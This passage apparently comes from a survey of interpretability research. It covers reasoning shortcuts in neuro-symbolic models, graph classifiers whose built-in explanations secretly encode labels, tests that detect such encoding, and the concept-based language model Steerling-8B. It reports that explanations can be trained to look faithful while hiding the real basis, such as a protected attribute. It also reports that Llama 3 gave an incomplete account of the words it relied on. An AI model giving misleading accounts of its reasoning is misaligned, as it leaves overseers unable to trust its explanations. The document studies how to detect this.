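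Driving is harder to study because it involves more concepts. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) includes BDD-OIA, a set of real dashcam images in which a model infers four possible actions from 20 related concepts. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies researchers have tried on it, including concept labels, and none prevented every shortcut.

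### When the model learns the rules too

A model that learns its rules can compensate for wrong concepts with wrong rules. In the parity task, the encoder only has to avoid giving an even digit and an odd digit the same value, because the label predictor can learn what each value implies. About 834 million maps from digits to values meet this condition, compared with 19.5 million when the rules are fixed.

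Some of these maps are harmless. If the encoder consistently reports 3 as 8 and 8 as 3, and the learned rules treat the two values accordingly, a person can rename them and recover both the digits and the rules. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore say that a model has the intended semantics if there is a reversible relabelling $\psi$ for which

$$\alpha(g)=\psi(g)\quad\text{and}\quad\beta(c)=\beta^*(\psi^{-1}(c)),$$

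where $\beta$ stands for the learned rules. The relabelling may reorder the concepts and rename the values of each, but it may not merge values or mix concepts. A model that gets every training label right without meeting this definition has a joint reasoning shortcut. In the parity task, relabelling accounts for only $10!$ of the 834 million maps, or about 3.6 million.

They also prove when labels are enough to identify both parts. The true concepts must be recoverable from the input, and they must determine the label. When probability is divided between two concept combinations with different answers, the label predictor must not give any answer a higher probability than the highest it gives under either combination alone. If these conditions hold and no deterministic joint shortcut exists, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics.

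The digit sum with all pairs meets the requirement even when the model has to learn addition. If the encoder gave two different digits $a$ and $a'$ the same value, the model would predict the same sum for $a+b$ and $a'+b$, so at least one prediction would be wrong. The encoder must therefore give each digit its own value, so it can only relabel the digits.

Even without shortcuts, training could give concepts the wrong meaning. When Bortolotti and colleagues removed a term that encourages the bottleneck to spread its predictions over all ten digits, the model's label score stayed at 0.98 but its concept score fell to 0.74. The absence of shortcuts guarantees that concepts have the right meaning only if the model fits perfectly.

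On the parity task, two other models that learned their rules scored at least 0.94 on labels but only 0.07 on concepts. Their concept collapse, the share of available values that the encoder never uses, was 0.80. They were evidently using two of the ten digits, the minimum needed to tell odd from even. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple solutions. Espinosa Zarlenga expects gradient descent to favour the supplied concepts because using them is simple, but here it favoured the wrong concepts for a similar reason.

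Learned rules can fail on new combinations of familiar digits. In a further experiment, each training pair had two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. Each test pair had an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can fit the training pairs by assigning 1 to odd digits and 0 to even ones, then subtracting the second value from the first. On the test pairs, this gives −1, which is not a valid label.

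The bottleneck scored 0.99 on the familiar combinations and 0.01 on the new ones. Teaching it the correct rules for true concept values did not help, because its encoder did not produce those values. Concept labels alone raised the score on new combinations to 0.40. With both kinds of supervision it reached 0.97, but the learned rules scored only 0.69 on those combinations, with large differences between runs.

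### Checking the rules before training

Shortcuts depend on the rules and the training combinations, so a designer can look for them before training. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat this search as a constraint puzzle in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*. In a small example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. If each image must get a different digit, there are eight solutions, because either {0, 3} or {1, 2} can be the outer pair, with the other in the middle, and each pair can go in either order.

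Labelling the second image as a 1 leaves two solutions, because the third must then be a 2 while the first and last can still change places. (Takemura and colleagues give the number as four, which is correct if different images may share a digit.)

Takemura and colleagues prove that checking whether any two concepts can change places is necessary but not sufficient to rule out shortcuts. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require only that each digit be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The readings 0-1-2, 1-2-0 and 2-0-1 all fit, but exchanging two digits in any of them breaks a rule.

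They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete. A single wrong map that satisfies the rules proves that a shortcut exists, and a computer can check such a map quickly. Proving that there are no shortcuts is as hard as proving that a logical formula has no solution, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Finding the smallest set of extra rules that removes the shortcuts is NP-hard.

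These results concern the worst case. Takemura and colleagues' program lists the valid maps and adds constraints until only the intended one remains. They tested it on eight benchmark tasks. For larger tasks, a tool in the 2024 benchmark suite estimates the number of shortcuts without listing them. Both methods require someone to write down the concepts and rules, and a finding of no shortcuts applies only to the combinations that appear in training.

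### Concept labels, extra tasks and prototypes

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts. In the parity task with fixed rules, labelling the images of one digit determines how the encoder should map that digit and whether it should keep parity, but leaves $5^9$ (about two million) possible maps. Labelling nine digits still leaves five maps, since the encoder can map the tenth to any digit of the right parity. An encoder that reads the whole scene may need labels for every combination of concepts, because it can learn the labelled combinations correctly and still get the rest wrong.

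Training on a second task with the same concepts can also rule out unintended maps. The two examples 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 leave 60 possible maps. If the model must also say whether the first digit is greater than the second, 15 remain. If it must give the product instead, four remain, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product, although Marconato and colleagues say that only the intended map remains. All three tasks together leave only the intended map.

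Changing the rules is sometimes possible. Marconato and colleagues suggest adding a rule that a red light and a green light cannot appear together. An encoder that reports pedestrians as red lights would then break the rule whenever a pedestrian appears with a green light. Digit addition has no comparable rule to add, because the task already specifies the arithmetic completely.

Some remedies try to stop the encoder from merging concepts without using concept labels. One requires the model to reconstruct the image from its concepts, which is hard if a 3 and a 5 have the same value. Reconstruction is still possible when concepts are swapped one for one, so this remedy would still allow 28,800 maps in the parity task. When Bortolotti and colleagues added reconstruction and similar methods to the bottleneck on that task, neither the concepts nor the rules improved. Contrastive learning trains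 the encoder to give altered copies of an image the same concepts and different images different ones. It did reduce merging, and concept labels improved every measure.

Prototypes make better use of a few labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, represent each image by a list of numbers, $z$, and each concept by a prototype, $m_c$, the average of the lists for its labelled examples. The probability of concept $c$ depends on how close the image is to each prototype:

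$$p(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-\lVert z-m_c\rVert^2)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(-\lVert z-m_{c'}\rVert^2)}.$$

The model can therefore classify an image as a 3 only by placing it near the labelled 3s. As it learns to satisfy the rules, it compares every unlabelled image directly with the labelled ones, whereas in an ordinary network a labelled example affects an unlabelled image only through the shared weights.

With one labelled example per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 score from 4 to 96 percent on a version of digit addition, and from 25 to 94 percent on a task about logical patterns of shapes. The theory behind the prototypes assumes that all images of a concept lie closest to the same prototype. That is plausible for handwritten digits, but less so for pedestrians, who vary in appearance and may fill only a small part of the picture. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also report improvements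 on BDD-OIA, although shortcuts remained there.

Two later designs also change how the rules guide the encoder. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) keeps one labelled example per concept but prepares the rules in advance, so the same training loss works for every task. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) tie each network output to exactly one logical statement and report far fewer shortcuts on digit tasks than with earlier methods. But systems that apply the same rules exactly, with equally flexible encoders, have the same deterministic shortcuts. A new design that changes neither the rules nor the encoder's flexibility can only make training less likely to reach a shortcut.

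### Models that show which concepts are ambiguous

Designers who can't remove the shortcuts can try to make the model uncertain about the affected concepts. Ordinary neuro-symbolic models tend to be confident even when their concepts are wrong. The BEARS method trains several encoders with the same rules and rewards them for finding different solutions. One may report pedestrians as red lights, and another may do the opposite. Their averaged prediction is uncertain about both concepts but confident about green lights, on which the encoders agree.

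A single encoder usually cannot represent this uncertainty, because most models predict each concept independently. Suppose the task is to label whether two binary digits differ, and the image shows 1 and 0. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 leaves every label correct, so an encoder trained without concept labels should give "1, 0" and "0, 1" a probability of one half each. But if it predicts the digits independently and gives each value a probability of one half, all four pairs get a quarter, including "0, 0" and "1, 1", and the correct label gets only 50 percent. Training penalizes this, so the encoder becomes confident in one reading, which may be wrong.

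Marconato and colleagues report that five to ten encoders are enough for BEARS in practice. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids the independence assumption by using a single model that fills in the concepts step by step, and it performs about as well or better. Neither method corrects the concepts, but annotators can use either one to decide which concepts to label first. In the experiments Marconato and colleagues describe, choosing concepts this way required fewer labels than choosing them by an ordinary model's uncertainty.

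### Why corrections and short explanations miss the error

If a model's rules are fixed and correct, and a person corrects every concept, the model always gives the right answer, whatever its encoder has learned. Correcting one concept at a time is more informative but hard to interpret. Suppose a scene contains a pedestrian and no red light, but the model reports a red light and no pedestrian. It still correctly decides to stop. If a person changes "red light" to 0, the model gives the wrong answer, "go", and it returns to "stop" only when the person also changes "pedestrian" to 1.

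The temporary mistake shows that something was wrong with the original concepts, but it doesn't show what the encoder has learned. The encoder may have swapped the two concepts, or it may report both pedestrians and red lights as red lights and never report a pedestrian. Both errors produce the same values for this scene and the same response to corrections.

If the encoder in the parity task reports every odd digit as 1, correcting a reported 1 to the true 3 doesn't change whether the sum is odd or even. The error is in the encoder, and the rule does use both digits, but someone who sees that corrections never change the answer might conclude that the model ignores its concepts.

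Counting the concepts used to produce an answer is even less informative, because the driving rule uses only two, whatever the encoder has learned. The Sidechannel Independence Score cannot detect the error either, because it is always 100 percent for a model with no side channel.

To identify the error, someone has to compare the encoder's reports with the true concept values on a set of labelled images. A confusion matrix, which counts how often the encoder reports each value for each true value, shows whether it has swapped two concepts or merged them. Without concept labels, a designer can train several models and see whether their concepts agree. Disagreement shows that the task labels don't determine what the concepts mean, but agreement is weaker evidence that they do, since simplicity bias may lead every model to the same shortcut.

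## Graph classifiers that point to irrelevant evidence

Select-then-predict models explain an answer by showing the part of the input it came from, rather than by using named concepts that people can check against labelled images. One network, the selector, picks out a few words, pixels or other pieces of the input, and a second network, the classifier, computes the answer from those pieces alone. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) traces the design to work on text by Lei and colleagues in 2016 and gives the usual argument for it, that the selected words must be responsible for the answer because the classifier uses nothing else.

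Researchers have built many such models for graphs. A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers, repeatedly updates it using the numbers of neighbouring nodes, and combines the results into an answer. As *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) explains, the natural explanation here is a subgraph, the nodes and edges that mattered. For a graph $G$, a selector $e$ and a classifier $g$, the model computes

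$$f(G)=g(e(G)).$$

The selector receives the whole graph, so its choice of subgraph $R=e(G)$ can carry information, much as the choice of rule can in the Concept-based Memory Reasoner. The design may therefore not be faithful, although it looks faithful by construction because the classifier receives only $R$.

Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, found early signs that built-in explanations can be unfaithful when they compared them with random subgraphs of the same size. One model, GISST, learned to concentrate on a small subgraph when predicting whether a compound crosses the blood–brain barrier. Keeping only its explanation changed whether the answer was correct for 29 percent of compounds, compared with 21 percent for random subgraphs. The 29 percent figure varied a lot between runs, so the random subgraphs may not really have been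 better, but faithful explanations should have done much better than random subgraphs.

### A label hidden in the selection

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a model that has to tell pneumonia from a common cold. A selector works out the likely diagnosis from the full medical record, then passes the classifier the patient's height if the diagnosis is pneumonia, or hair colour if it is a cold. The classifier can ignore the values and predict the diagnosis from which feature it received, and it will be as accurate as a model that uses the whole record.

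Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) had proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that training can favour such codes when selectors and classifiers learn together under a penalty on the number of selected features. If the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution selects at most one feature per example.

An image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels and only ten possible labels, so the position of one pixel is more than enough to encode the label. A method called L2X, limited to one pixel per image, reached 96.0 percent accuracy. Jethani and colleagues then gave the same pixels to a predictor that had not learned the code, and accuracy fell to 11.4 percent, about the level of guessing.

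Leaving a feature out can also carry information. *Hide&Seek* (2026) constructs a selector that normally shows a certain feature but omits it when its value falls in a particular range. The omission then reveals that the value is in that range, and it also makes the explanation smaller.

Puli and colleagues turned this idea into a definition. Let $x_v$ be the values of the selected features $v$, and let $E_v$ record whether the selector chose exactly those features. An explanation encodes the label $y$ if, for some selections that actually occur,

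$$y\not\perp E_v\mid x_v=a.$$

In words, someone who already knows that the features have the values $a$ learns something further about the label from learning that the selector chose those features.

In one of their examples, $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three coin flips, each 0 or 1. The label matches $a$ 90 percent of the time when $c$ is 1, and matches $b$ 90 percent of the time when $c$ is 0. The selector shows $a$ in the first case and $b$ in the second, but never $c$. If we know only that $a=1$, the probability that the label is 1 is 0.7, the average of 0.9 (when $c=1$) and 0.5 (when $c=0$). If we also know that the selector chose $a$, we can infer that $c=1$, and the probability rises to 0.9. The explanation shows a relevant input but omits $c$, which determines whether that input is relevant.

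### The theorem for graphs

Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, proved that several published graph models can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations that are entirely irrelevant. They assume that every graph contains the same few nodes, one for each possible label, which they call an anchor set. Let $\phi(G)$ be the correct label of $G$, and let $z_y$ be the anchor node assigned to label $y$. The proof uses

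$$e(G)=z_{\phi(G)},\qquad g(z_y)=y.$$

The selector computes the label and picks the node assigned to it, and the classifier maps that node back to the label. For five designs, including GSAT and SMGNN, no other solution has a lower expected loss. The theorem assumes that the selector marks each node as either fully relevant or irrelevant and selects at least one.

In the paper's example, each graph has red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node without any edges. The label is 1 if there are more blue nodes than red, and 0 otherwise. The selector compares the red and blue counts, then selects the green node for 0 or the violet node for 1. For a graph with five red and three blue nodes, it selects the green node, and the classifier correctly outputs 0. A user would conclude that the green node was the evidence, although every graph has one. A model that swapped the roles of green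 and violet could be equally accurate.

The training objective does not prevent this. SMGNN's loss adds a penalty of $\lambda/|V|$ for each selected node, where $|V|$ is the number of nodes in the graph and $\lambda$ is a constant. In this ten-node graph, selecting the green node adds $\lambda/10$ to the loss. Three red nodes would be real evidence, because they alone are enough to match all the blue nodes, but selecting them adds $3\lambda/10$. The penalty therefore favours a one-node code over sufficient evidence, and it is the same whether that node is green or red.

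Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, had already studied what these penalties reward when the classifier labels every subgraph correctly. In that case, the penalties favor the smallest subgraph with the same label as the whole graph. This explanation is ideal if the label depends on whether a pattern, such as a chemical group, is present, because the smallest subgraph is the pattern itself. For other tasks it can be uninformative. For example, "the graph has an edge" and "every node has an edge" are different rules, but a single edge is a smallest explanation for a yes answer to either. The 2026 theorem does not require the classifier to label subgraphs correctly, so the classifier can learn an arbitrary code.

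Real graphs may have no nodes in common, so Azzolin and colleagues extend their result to small subgraphs that appear in only some of the graphs. The extended result requires each graph to contain a subgraph that is assigned to its label and is no larger than the true explanation. The selector must also be able to compute the label and mark the right node. In the colour example, messages along edges would never reach the green and violet nodes, so the networks in the experiments also gave every node a summary of the whole graph.

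Someone who controls training can plant such explanations. Azzolin and colleagues trained GSAT, SMGNN and a third design, DIR, on four data sets to give explanations such as background pixels or punctuation marks. Accuracy was never more than two percentage points lower than with ordinary training, and it was higher in three of the twelve cases. The explanations closely matched the intended ones in all but one case.

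Planted explanations can also look convincing. In another experiment, images of digits had coloured corners that revealed the label. The models learned to show only the digit as their explanation, and they classified almost every image correctly. Swapping the corner colours for those of another digit reduced accuracy to 3.4 percent for GSAT and 0.1 percent for SMGNN. A company could hide its use of a protected attribute, such as race, in the same way.

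### What ordinary training produced

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the three designs with their normal objectives, choosing settings that favoured small explanations. Besides the coloured graphs, they used handwritten digits split into small patches, molecules that may or may not cause mutations, and short texts with positive or negative sentiment. They added an isolated comma and full stop to every text so that neither could reveal the label. The table gives average accuracy in percent and describes typical explanations, mostly from a single training run.

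| Task | Model | Accuracy | What the explanations showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | GSAT | 100.0 | One red node or one blue node |
| Red and blue nodes | DIR | 98.0 | The violet node or one blue node |
| Red and blue nodes | SMGNN | 98.9 | The green and violet nodes, or nothing |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7 | The digit and some background |
| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8 | Background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6 | Common atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen |
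| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9 | Common atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen |
| Texts | GSAT | 84.0 | The whole text |
| Texts | DIR | 82.5 | The comma and full stop, or words such as "the" |
| Texts | SMGNN | 83.0 | Emotional words |

The results omit DIR on the digit and molecule tasks because it did not learn them well enough. On the other tasks, DIR learned codes even though the theorem does not cover it. DIR keeps a fixed share of the nodes, and reducing that share from 50 to 1 percent on the coloured graphs lowered accuracy by only about two points. SMGNN learned a code that the theorem excludes, in which an empty explanation stands for one of the two labels.

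GSAT's explanations of the coloured graphs look more reasonable, since red and blue are the colours that matter. But one red node cannot show that red nodes are at least as common as blue ones, so these explanations also leave out most of the evidence. For the molecules, Azzolin and colleagues note that the highlighted atoms alone reveal little about mutations, but they acknowledge that nobody can tell by looking whether such an explanation is faithful.

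On the same digits, GSAT's explanations mostly highlighted the digit and SMGNN's highlighted the background. So ordinary training can produce irrelevant explanations but does not always, and accuracy alone would not show which kind a model had learned. The preference for small explanations probably made codes more likely, although designers often want small explanations because they are easy to read.

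### Sufficiency and necessity tests

Researchers usually test such explanations by changing the graph and running the model again. A sufficiency test keeps the explanation and changes the rest of the graph, and the explanation passes if the model's answer stays the same. A necessity test changes the explanation itself, which passes if the answer changes.

To compare tests, Azzolin and colleagues calculate what share of explanations each one rejects. For a set $D$ of graphs with their explanations, the rejection ratio of a sufficiency test is

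$$\mathrm{RejRatio}(D)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(G,R)\in D}\max_{G'\in\mathcal I}\mathbf 1\{f(G)\ne f(G')\}.$$

Here $\mathcal I$ is the set of changed graphs that the test allows, and the indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the answer changes and 0 otherwise. Because the formula takes a maximum, the test rejects an explanation if even one of these graphs changes the answer. A necessity test instead rejects an explanation if any change it allows leaves the answer the same. Azzolin and colleagues tried up to 50 changes per graph, and also counted an answer as changed if the model became very uncertain.

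The green node from the earlier example passes all the usual tests. If everything else is deleted, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, so the answer is still 0. Deleting only edges doesn't change the colours, so the answer stays the same. Replacing the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph that has the same label also preserves the answer. Deleting the green node leaves the classifier without its code, so the answer becomes uncertain and the node counts as necessary.

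In this last test, the classifier does depend on the green node. A necessity test can't distinguish a node that carries a code from one that carries evidence. The test can also reject a good explanation. The 2025 paper by Azzolin and colleagues describes a classifier that checks whether a graph has any edges. One edge is enough to justify a yes, but deleting it doesn't change the answer if the graph has others.

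The researchers can measure these failures because they know the planted explanations are bad. The table gives rejection ratios in percent, as ranges across the three designs. A good test should score near 100 in the first four columns and near zero in the last, which covers explanations that Azzolin and colleagues built to contain all the relevant evidence on the colour and digit tasks.

| Test | Colours | Digits | Molecules | Texts | Good explanations |
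|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything else | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 | 1–22 |
| Delete the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 | – |
| Delete edges elsewhere | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 | 0–15 |
| Replace everything else | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 | 35–93 |
| New test (EST) | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 | 1–7 |

On the molecules from the MUTAG data set, deleting the explanation exposed only 4 to 5 percent of the bad explanations. The replacement test caught 99 percent, but it also rejected many good explanations on other tasks, so it may have scored well partly because it tends to reject everything.

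### The Extension Sufficiency Test

The last row of the table is a test that Azzolin and colleagues designed, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It considers every graph between the explanation and the full input:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R,G)=\max_{R\subseteq G'\subseteq G}d\bigl(f(G),f(G')\bigr),$$

where $d$ measures how far apart two outputs are. In practice, a program keeps the explanation, deletes each other node with a probability of one half, then does the same to the remaining edges outside the explanation. It repeats this 50 times and reports the largest change in the output.

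In the graph with five red and three blue nodes, a random deletion leaves more blue nodes than red about 14 percent of the time. The selector then switches to violet and the answer changes, so at least one of 50 attempts will almost certainly expose the green node. With 60 red and 30 blue nodes, the chance that any of 50 attempts succeeds is under 3 percent, which probably explains much of the low score on the coloured graphs. When Azzolin and colleagues allowed more attempts for GSAT on this task, the rejection ratio rose to about 65 percent, while the other tests improved little or levelled off at around 17 percent.

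In some cases, more attempts would not help. If a graph has red nodes but no blue ones, no deletion can change the answer, and the green node passes EST. EST also accepts explanations that include too much. It rejected none of GSAT's explanations of the texts, because each contained the whole text and left nothing to delete.

EST can also raise false alarms, since a graph with half its nodes missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may change the classifier's prediction. Azzolin and colleagues accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a misleading explanation.

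On the normally trained models, EST's results mostly matched what people could see. EST rejected 99.5 percent of SMGNN's digit explanations, which showed background, and 2.4 percent of GSAT's. In the run where SMGNN showed the green and violet nodes for one label, EST rejected 99 percent of those explanations, while deleting everything outside them flagged none.

### Judging the values apart from the choice

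The earlier work on encoding suggested another check, which measures how well the selected values predict the label when the choice of values carries no information. Jethani and colleagues do this with a test called EVAL-X, which trains a separate predictor on randomly chosen features so that it can't learn a code from the choice. EVAL-X produced the 11.4 percent for L2X's single pixels.

They also used such a predictor to train a new selector, REAL-X. On digits, it reached 86.7 percent under EVAL-X. Two radiologists ranked explanations from four methods on 50 chest x-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the other methods' averages ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

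Puli and colleagues proved that an explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But that score may be unattainable when explanations have to be small. In the coin example, suppose the explanation may show only one value. Always showing $c$ encodes nothing, but $c$ alone gives no information about the label, so the average log-probability of the correct label is −0.69. The selector that switches between $a$ and $b$ encodes, yet it scores higher, at −0.44.

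Their own score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice:

$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb E\bigl[I(E_v;y\mid x_v=a)\bigr].$$

The switching selector's choice carries about 0.10 units of information about the label (in natural logarithms). With $\alpha=20$, the value Puli and colleagues used, its score falls to about −2.5, well below the −0.69 for always showing $c$. They proved that for any pair of explanations, one encoding and one not, a large enough $\alpha$ gives the encoding one the lower score. In practice, though, both terms of the score are estimates from trained networks and can be wrong.

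They used this score and found encoding in REAL-X itself. In one task, a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, and the selector could show only one patch. REAL-X showed the relevant picture for every image and left out the coloured patch.

They also tested the language model Llama 3 on short reviews that described a day and a film with one adjective each. Some reviews ended with an instruction to swap the adjectives. They asked the model to list every word it had relied on. For more than 70 percent of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied.

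Azzolin and colleagues argue that these checks do not transfer easily to graphs, because deleting nodes at random can change the correct label. Deleting three of the five red nodes in the earlier example leaves more blue nodes than red, but the training data would still label the graph 0. A predictor trained on such graphs would learn from contradictory examples. EST avoids this problem because it runs the original model on each reduced graph instead of training a new predictor.

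## A language model with named concepts built in

A select-then-predict model's choice of what to show can conceal the reasons for its prediction. An additive explanation lists every contribution to a score, so anyone can check that none is missing. Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, produces such explanations with more than 100,000 concepts. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe how they built and tested it.

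### A hidden state rewritten as a sum

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$. It then scores each possible token $y$ by multiplying $h$ by that token's list of weights, $W_y$. Steerling has about eight billion parameters and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers. It scores tokens in the same way, but it fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, while most language models predict one token after another.

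Just before the scoring step, a concept module rewrites the hidden state as

$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j+\varepsilon.$$

The first sum covers 33,732 known concepts, which have names and training labels. The other covers 101,196 discovered concepts, which have neither when training starts. Each concept has a fixed vector ($K_i$ or $U_j$) and an activation between 0 and 1 ($k_i$ or $u_j$), which the module computes from $h$. The residual, $\varepsilon$, is whatever the two sums leave over. Because scoring is linear, each token's score splits in the same way:

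$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_iK_i^\top W_y+\sum_j u_jU_j^\top W_y+\varepsilon^\top W_y.$$

If "tenant-landlord legal relations" has an activation of 0.9 and its vector multiplied by the weights for "deposit" gives 3, the concept adds 2.7 to the score of "deposit".

This split is exact because the module defines the residual as $h$ minus the two sums, so adding all three parts gives $h$ back, as Madsen and colleagues note. That weakens the split as an explanation. If someone replaced every concept vector in the finished model with random numbers, the residual would change to make up the difference, the scores would stay the same, and the contributions would still add up. Defining a residual in the same way would give any ordinary language model an exact additive breakdown. The architecture therefore doesn't restrict what the model can compute, and any real connection between concepts and answers has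 to come from training.

To create this tie, training sometimes replaces the known activations with the true labels. It also applies random dropout to the residual, at a rate of 10 percent in the main training run and 30 percent later. These changes make the scores worse unless the concepts carry useful information. Other terms in the objective push the known activations towards their labels, train the discovered concepts to reconstruct what the known concepts miss, and penalise linear correlation between the two groups.

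*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier version of the design that had no residual, so every score had to come from concepts. Madsen and colleagues later tested this version on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending from four options, was about 31 percent without the residual and 36 percent with it, and they kept the residual.

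### Where the names come from

Madsen and colleagues had a language model write about 500 million short tags for 44 million passages of text. They clustered the tags, had the language model name each cluster, and merged near-duplicates. This produced about 33,600 topics. They then added labels for tone, demographic references and matters relevant to alignment. A smaller network assigned these labels to 11 billion training passages. A language model rated the smaller network's choices on new passages from 1 to 5, and the average was 2.94, where 3 means the concept is moderately present.

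Nine annotators also looked at 100 concepts, using the words most typical of the passages that had each label. They found a recognisable concept in 55 percent of cases and judged 17 percent incoherent. For 34 concepts, annotators then rated possible names without knowing who had written them. The pipeline's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by people 3.50, and names of similar but different concepts 2.72 or less. This is good evidence that the names fit the labelled text, but the study didn't use Steerling's activations and so provides no evidence about them.

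The discovered concepts got their names after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes multiplying each concept's vector by the token weights to see which tokens it favours. One concept favoured British spellings, and another favoured words for "you" in six languages. Names chosen this way describe how a concept affects the output, but not what in a text activates it. On a coherence measure computed from the model's representations, discovered concepts mostly scored between 0.20 and 0.30 and known ones between 0.35 and 0.45. A language model rated the two groups about equally crisp, but it judged them by the same kind of token list used to name the discovered concepts.

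### Accuracy and the share of each part

Steerling averaged 51.6 percent on seven standard tests, compared with 48.2 for Llama 2 7B, 49.3 for DeepSeek 7B, 60.0 for Llama 3 8B and 67.3 for OLMo 2 7B. The other models used between 2 and 16 times as much training compute, so these scores don't isolate the concepts' effect on performance. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, and found that it only slightly changed how fast the loss falls with compute. A small effect is unsurprising because the module returns the hidden state unchanged.

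To measure how much the concepts contribute, they add up the sizes of the known and discovered contributions, ignoring signs, and divide by the total size of all three parts:

$$\frac{|p|+|q|}{|p|+|q|+|r|},$$

where $p$, $q$ and $r$ are the known, discovered and residual parts of a token's score. The average was 87.6 percent for the base model, which leaves 12.4 percent for the residual. After training to follow instructions, the concept share rose to 89.3 percent. Madsen and colleagues don't report the known and discovered shares separately, and the combined figure could describe very different models. In these invented examples, a token always has a score of 9:

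| Known | Discovered | Residual | Concept share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 1 | 89% |
| 20 | −12 | 1 | 97% |

In the middle row, almost all of the score comes from concepts that nobody defined in advance. In the bottom row, large contributions that mostly cancel each other raise the share.

Removing part of the model provides better evidence because it changes the computation. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that dropping the residual had only a small effect on several standard tests. But the discovered concepts stayed in place, so the test doesn't show how well the known concepts would perform alone. Madsen and colleagues report no test that removes the discovered concepts too, and no side-channel score that treats everything except the known concepts as the side channel.

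### Detection and matching words

Madsen and colleagues report a concept loss of 0.002, which is not precise enough to show whether the detector is good or useless. The labelling network assigned only about eight of the 33,732 concepts to each new passage, so a detector that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002.

Guide Labs gives a more informative figure, an AUC of 96.2 percent for detecting known concepts, where guessing would give 50. That is high, but an average concept appears in only about one passage in 4,000. Among 4,000 passages with one that contains the concept, about 150 of the others would, on average, rank above it. The training labels also came from a network, so a model that agreed with labels of the same kind would repeat that network's mistakes.

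In a separate test, a language model received each concept's name, its description and the tokens its vector favours most, and rated from 1 to 5 how well the tokens fit the concept. The base model's concepts averaged 3.77, where 4 means that most tokens fit. Madsen and colleagues give no score for shuffled names, which would show how highly the rating model scores tokens paired with the wrong concept.

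One experiment compared two smaller models. For the first, training kept supplying true concept labels half the time, and the match reached about 3.7. For the second, training phased the labels out completely, and the match stalled near 2.6. The two models did equally well on the language tests, and the contributions added up exactly in both, but the second model's vectors fitted their names much worse.

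### Steering towards a concept

To steer the model, Madsen and colleagues add a concept's vector to the hidden state at several layers while it writes. A language model then rates, from 0 to 2, how strongly the text expresses the concept and how well it reads. The harmonic mean of the two is high only if both are. They tested 72 randomly chosen concepts:

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
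|---|---|---|---|
| After main training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After main training, concept described in prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After main training, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering works, although a simple prompt gave a slightly better balance than steering did even after further training. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that in an earlier test on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each, steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered quality from 1.633 to 1.371.

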